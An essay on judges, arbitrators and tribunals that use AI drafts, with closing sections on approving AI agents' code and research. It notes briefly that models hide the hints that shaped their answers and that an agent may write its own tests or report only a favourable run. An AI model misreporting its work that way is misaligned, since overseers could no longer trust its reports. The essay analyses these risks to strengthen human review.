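| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of their decisions, although the designers' reading of the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran doubt that all the departures from that reading were mistakes, because the South Dakota standard leaves room for judgment. They also doubt that strict rule-following makes a better judge, since few people would prefer law students to experienced judges. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, so they may have done worse than they would in court.

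GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it followed the South Dakota standard every time and never followed the Wyoming rule. It may have always favoured the law of the state where both people had lived. If a Wyoming judge had used it to draft rulings on these facts, every draft would have applied the wrong state's law, while GPT-5 would have applied the right one each time. The two Llama models tended to avoid the cap, as the judges did. A court's choice of software could therefore affect who wins in many similar cases if judges usually accept the drafts, which Posner and Saran did not test.

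Law clerks have leanings too, but Supreme Court clerks usually leave after a year, and different justices hire different people. Thousands of judges could use the same model for years. Each would see one well-argued draft at a time, and only someone who compared many drafts would notice the model's leanings.

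## Which parts of the old tests carry over to AI, and what would a working test require?

A shared model's leanings would matter less if every judge who used it still decided independently. The rulings on secretaries and clerks are the obvious source of a test for that independence. TechCred, in *The Arbitrator's Mandate Is Older Than AI*, argues that courts need no new doctrine, because the law has forbidden arbitrators to delegate the reasoning of an award since *Sacheri* in 1989.

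TechCred was writing about *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court ruling that Blake summarised. A care facility had claimed about $1.2 million for keeping beds available without pay for 23 months, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that the only legal authorities behind the award's reasoning did not exist, and that Sheehan inferred from this, on the balance of probabilities, that the arbitrator had delegated the decision.

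TechCred is right that the rule is old. But courts have applied it leniently to human assistants because of what they believed about assistants and the people they work for. The argument for letting assisted decisions stand has roughly these premises:

1. A person can hear advice and still judge independently.
2. Writing the reasons is different from making the decision.
3. A decision-maker who checks a draft and signs it makes the text their own.
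4. Courts can normally believe decision-makers about how they worked.
5. The parties knew that there was an assistant.

### Advice from a model

The premise about advice holds for any single conversation. A judge who asks a model which side has the better case, and then disagrees with it, has judged as independently as if she had asked a clerk. A model also has some advantages as an adviser. Posner and Saran began their research hoping that AI might decide cases without "careerist instincts", and a model does not need a reference from the judge or a job at one of the law firms. Researchers can also give a fixed version of a model the same case a hundred times and change one fact, which they cannot do with a clerk.

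A model has no career to protect, but its answers can still shift toward what its user thinks. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, but a judge who reveals which way she is leaning may still get her own opinion back with better arguments and mistake it for a second opinion.

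A model can also write fluent reasons for either outcome within a minute, so fluent writing is weak evidence that a draft is right. A clerk who has to defend the wrong side may struggle for a week and then tell the judge that the opinion won't work. But a judge can ask a model to write the best case for each side before she asks for a recommendation, and few clerks would have time to do that.

The larger difference is scale. Suppose 1,000 judges face the same new question of law, each with a clerk, and 5% of the clerks get it wrong. Fifty judges receive bad advice, and their rulings conflict with the others, which soon brings the question to an appeal court. If all 1,000 judges use one model and it gets the question wrong, they all receive the same bad advice. If most follow it, there may be no conflict to attract attention. Popplewell's test applies to each decision-maker separately, so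 every one of these judges could pass it.

Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, argues that human bias varies from one decision-maker to the next, whereas a model's leanings come from its developer's choices. Human decision-makers must also disclose conflicts and can be challenged, but no individual is accountable for a model's result. A secretary owes personal duties of independence and an AI system does not, as the website International Arbitration notes, so a conflict check for AI would have to cover the supplier. For example, a court should not use a company's model to draft a ruling in a copyright suit against that company.

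### Drafts and the reasons behind them

A South African case is close to *Yukos*. Writing about AI in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls drafting the award in that case as a trainee in 1999, following the views and directions of the arbitrator, Peter Reynolds. Reynolds restructured the draft and made substantive edits. The losing company learned of the draft from Reynolds's itemised fees and asked the courts to review the award. The Supreme Court of Appeal sided with Reynolds because the parties had agreed that his assistant would do substantive work. In its view, the ultimate question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

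Milo would apply the same test to AI. It works well when a draft follows a judge's instructions, but is harder to apply when the draft also supplies the conclusion. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), a paper about AI in scholarship, separates "routine delegation", such as formatting, from "cognitive delegation", in which a researcher relies on a model's output to decide which claims, sources or interpretations should count. The same task, done with the same tool, can be either kind. A judge who has already rejected a witness's evidence and asks for a paragraph explaining why is doing something close to dictation. But if she asks for the paragraph to find out whether to believe the witness, she has handed over part of the judgment.

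The findings of Chen and colleagues also complicate the idea that drafting and deciding are separate. A model may recommend refusing a claim because the applicant's English is clumsy, but write only that the claim was late. The judge checks the dates, finds that the claim was late and signs. Her stated reason is true, but she might have excused the delay if the draft had not steered her away from that question. Human judges also rationalise, as Meliniotis accepts. But a judge who rationalises has at least reached the conclusion herself, and a colleague can ask her about it.

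### Checking, honesty and notice

Checking a draft makes it the judge's own only if the check could change the result, and that takes time. A model could draft the longest decision in *P v Q* in minutes, but the chairman would need just as long to read it. Judges used to receive only as many drafts as people could write. With AI, a court under pressure can increase the number of drafts until nobody has time to check them.

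Courts have begun to treat fabricated authorities as evidence that nobody checked, but they disagree about the consequences. In the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), Judge Opperman dealt with 11 discrepancies in an acting judge's ruling, including a case that did not exist. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case, but made no finding because the acting judge had not yet had a hearing. The appeal court decided the matter afresh and reached the same result. Judge Opperman added that, if she could have concluded that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of the constitutional right to a hearing before a court.

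Opperman also quoted a much stricter July 2026 ruling by India's Supreme Court, under which a judgment that relies on a hallucinated precedent is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the precedent made no difference. Sheehan took a middle position. According to Daily Jus' *No Delegation of Judgment* (2026), he said that not every award with false references, or with AI as a drafting tool, should meet the same fate. His position seems the best of the three. One fake case among twenty real ones shows that someone failed to check a citation, but if every authority is fake, the arbitrator seems to have had little legal reasoning to test. The Indian rule is easier to apply, but it could invalidate the judgment of a judge who decided everything herself.

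Decision-makers used to have some added credibility because the people around them could expose a false account. The secretary in *P v Q* could have contradicted the chairman, and the Louisiana scheme came to light because the staff lawyer wrote letters about it. A model will not report misconduct to a newspaper, and no court can cross-examine it or discipline it for lying. Popplewell took the chairman's remark that he and the secretary had "worked cheek by jowl" as a sign of careful supervision. A supervisor who works beside one person for a year learns where that person tends to make mistakes, but a supplier can replace a model overnight. Logs could more than make up for the missing witness because they are more exact than anyone's memory, but only if the court keeps them and lets someone independent read them.

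The old tests assume that the parties know about the assistant, and this assumption carries over to AI least well. In both *P v Q* and the Reynolds case, the parties had agreed to the assistant, but litigants usually hear nothing about a judge's use of AI. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* recounts how the father's lawyers in *FJL v TGO* found the errors by auditing the citations and taking the results to a librarian. The firm concludes that the right to a human judge may be impossible to vindicate.

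Meliniotis points out that an adjudicator cannot call an old friend for a view on a live issue without telling the parties, and argues that the same must hold for ChatGPT. Judges do talk to clerks every day without telling anyone, but clerks, unlike the friend, belong to the court and work under its rules. A public chatbot is more like the friend, while a model that a court has chosen, tested and kept on its own servers is more like a clerk.

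### Does the signature, the writing or the accuracy matter?

Some people think that signing a decision makes a person responsible for it. The Hague court came close to this view in *Yukos*, when it held that the arbitrators could take responsibility for an assistant's drafts. According to Meliniotis, a signature means something even though judges and arbitrators rarely have to pay damages, because the signer undertakes to answer for the reasoning and the result.

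But an official who signs without having made the judgment, and who can neither explain the reasons nor withdraw them, has only agreed to take the blame. *When disclosure rules are not enough* calls responsibility "merely nominal" unless the person retains enough access to the reasons behind a claim. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) adds that readers should be able to tell who made the judgment, who can explain the reasons and who can withdraw them.

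Others believe a judge has to write the reasons because writing is part of thinking. Richard Posner held this view, and Blake advises decision-makers to keep AI out of their reasons entirely. The Quebec Superior Court gave the view its fullest legal support. The judge, Sheehan, quoted an appeal ruling to the same effect. He also relied on the secrecy of deliberations, which in Quebec bars arbitrators from discussing a case with outsiders once they begin considering it. This secrecy helped the party attacking the award, whereas in England it had kept P from the evidence it needed.

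Even Sheehan allowed arbitrators to use research assistants and clerks, provided that the decision-maker remains responsible for the drafting. English law lets the parties agree to an award without reasons, so writing reasons cannot be essential to deciding. Writing is a good way to test a conclusion, but defending the result aloud to a sceptical colleague tests it in much the same way. A judge could also satisfy a strict writing rule by copying out a model's conclusion by hand.

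Meliniotis proposes a different limit. He would let AI help express conclusions that the decision-maker has already reached independently, but not summarise submissions, identify issues or weigh evidence. Otherwise, he fears, the adjudicator will turn from author to editor and then to "mere publisher". The fear is reasonable, but his rule would also forbid what the tax judge did in *Evans v HMRC*, and it does not distinguish between a summary that a judge reads alongside the file and one that she reads instead of it.

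A third view is that accuracy is what counts. Meliniotis credits Eidenmüller and Varesis (2020) with asking why the law should care whether a machine or a person produced a result if it is equally good. The question is harder to dismiss if people make the result worse. In the earlier calculation from the puzzle experiments, human review reduced the number of correct answers from 950 to at most 891. If review by benefits officers had the same effect, at least 59 more people in every thousand would get a wrong decision.

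Meliniotis replies that even a perfectly accurate system leaves the loser with nobody who can answer for the decision. Accuracy also presupposes a right answer. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* quotes Eric Posner on close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." If the accuracy argument succeeds, it gives a legislature or the parties to a contract a reason to appoint software openly. It does not justify an official in signing a decision that software made, because that signature costs money and misleads the reader.

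It is unclear whether parties can appoint software to decide a dispute, at least in England. Contracts often tie an interest rate to the Bank of England's base rate, so an outside figure can bind the parties without an arbitrator. Meliniotis thinks courts should refuse to extend this to a model's verdict because a verdict, unlike a published fact such as the base rate, requires someone to weigh rival arguments. He thinks courts should still enforce a settlement that the parties sign after seeing the model's answer. No English court appears to have ruled on the point.

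### A working test

None of the three views is enough alone, but together with the earlier cases they suggest what a decision-maker should be able to show when AI has drafted the reasons:

1. Before seeing the draft, she recorded a provisional view and her main reason for it.
2. She had the whole file, and opened the parts on which the result depended.
3. She can defend the result without the tool, including against the losing side's best argument.
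4. She had the authority, knowledge and time to reject the draft, and would not have suffered for doing so.
5. She told the parties what the AI did, early enough for them to respond.

If a judge could not defend the result or could not realistically reject the draft, the decision was not hers. The early note is only evidence of who decided, because she may change her mind if the draft is good. She should then add a line explaining what persuaded her. Disclosure does not show who decided, but it lets the parties look for what a summary has left out. A judge who kept her use of AI secret may have decided the case herself and still treated the parties unfairly.

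The ability to defend the result is the best safeguard against the problem in *Sacheri*, where the arbitrators could not have assessed the lawyer's text however long they studied it. A court could test this ability by having a senior colleague question judges, in private and before release, about a random sample of their AI-assisted decisions. The judge who signs a perfect draft unchanged would pass easily, even though her text shows none of the usual signs that a judge has made a draft her own.

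Software can make some of the other steps hard to skip. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, argue that screen design affects how judges use a model's output. A court's system could keep the draft locked until the judge has saved her note, and show the source passage beside each finding. Judges might type "dismiss, no merit" every time just to open the draft, but a year of identical notes would suggest that they were doing so.

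### Forty files a day

A benefits tribunal member who received 40 files a day, each with a finished AI draft, would have 12 minutes per file in an eight-hour day without breaks. If the files averaged 55 pages, as in the Los Angeles debt cases, reading them all at a minute a page would take nearly 37 hours.

She could still meet the test in some cases. If someone appealed four months after a 30-day deadline and gave no explanation, twelve minutes is plenty of time for her to read the letter and the date stamp, note that the appeal is late, and then compare the draft with her note. But she can't decide in twelve minutes whether a claimant is exaggerating her back pain when the file contains three conflicting medical reports.

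Her power to reject drafts is also weaker than it looks. Suppose 5% of the drafts are wrong, or two a day, and replacing one takes her 90 minutes. Replacing both takes three hours, which leaves her about eight minutes for each of the other 38. She can finish on time by approving everything. Her contract may let her reject any draft, but because she has a quota to meet, each rejection leaves her less time for the other drafts or makes her finish late.

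The tribunal could sort the files. If 30 of them need only six minutes each, she can spend half an hour on each of the remaining ten. But if the model does the sorting, its sorting determines which people receive her attention, and a claimant whose case looks simple because the model missed something won't receive it. She could read a random sample of the "simple" files in full, which would offer some protection. If the tribunal doesn't have time for that, it would be more honest to call the decisions automated and offer a fresh human hearing to anyone who asks, as British law now does for many decisions.

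### Why approval rates prove little

The tribunal's managers might check her work by counting how often she approves the drafts. Suppose she receives 200, of which 190 are right. A perfect reviewer would approve 190, or 95%, and a rubber-stamper would approve all 200. The gap is only five percentage points, and chance can make it much smaller. If each draft has a 5% chance of being wrong, a perfect reviewer will usually approve between about 184 and 196 drafts in a batch of 200.

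A lazy reviewer who knows that managers are watching can also reject one draft in 20 at random. She will approve 190 of every 200 on average, so her record will look like the perfect reviewer's, but she will catch only about one wrong draft in every two batches.

Planting errors separates these people much better. The managers could mix 20 wrong drafts with 180 right ones in a trial set, then count how many wrong drafts a reviewer catches and how many right ones she rejects. These counts correspond to the two measures Williams uses.

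| Reviewer | Approved in an ordinary batch of 200 | Planted errors caught, of 20 | Right drafts rejected, of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 190 | 20 | 0 |
| Rubber-stamper | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects one in 20 at random | About 190 | About 1 | About 9 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 20 | 180 |

Twenty planted drafts are enough to expose a reviewer who rubber-stamps, but too few to measure a careful reviewer's catch rate precisely. If she catches 14, her true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. With 100 planted drafts and 70 catches, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. The count should also weight each error by the harm it would do, since missing a wrong date is less serious than missing the page that proves the claim.

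People may catch more errors when they expect them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A trial in which a tenth of the drafts are wrong will therefore probably overstate how well a reviewer catches errors when they are rarer. Airports reduce this problem by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. A tribunal could similarly slip invented cases into the daily queue and withdraw them once the reviewer has signed, so that no real claimant suffers.

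Planting errors has other limits. Testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and the dangerous ones may be those that neither they nor the reviewer would recognise. Close cases have no agreed answer, so nobody can mark a reviewer wrong for approving either outcome. A high score shows that a reviewer usually reviews properly, but not that she did so in a particular complainant's case. The complainant would still need the note, the logs and an explanation from her. An arbitrator who decides five cases a year would never see enough planted drafts for a useful score.

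### Signing off on the work of AI agents

The same problem now arises at some companies where AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) write most of the code or lead research tasks, and employees approve the results. Much of this approval does not need to be personal in the way a judge's decision does. Nobody has a right to have one particular engineer decide how a button looks, and the company can test code by running it. If automatic tests catch errors better than people do, the accuracy argument supports relying on them, and the company can drop the sign-off for that kind of change.

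The test applies when a company tells its customers, a regulator or its board that a person made a decision, such as releasing a product or giving an agent access to payment records. Before seeing the agent's code, the engineer would write down what the change should do and what it must not touch. She would then review the code, the test results and the record of the agent's actions, rather than the agent's summary of them. She should be able to explain without the agent's help why the change is safe and how to undo it. Her targets also need to leave room for her to delay a release. Passing the tests is weaker evidence if the agent wrote them as well as the code, and a second agent checking the work may miss the same errors if it runs on the same model.

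Programmers have planted errors in code for decades. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed in the early 1970s that teams insert known bugs to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers find six real bugs and 15 of the 20 planted ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers catch about 75% of them, so the code probably had eight real bugs and still has two. Companies can plant the bugs in a copy of the code, where a missed one harms nobody.

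Research is harder to check because an agent may choose what to try as well as how to report it. If an agent runs 40 versions of an experiment on an effect that does not exist, there is an 87% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. If the agent writes up only that version, the scientist who approves the paper can verify every number in it and still approve a false discovery. To make the conclusion her own, she would have to see the other 39 runs or decide beforehand which experiment would count.
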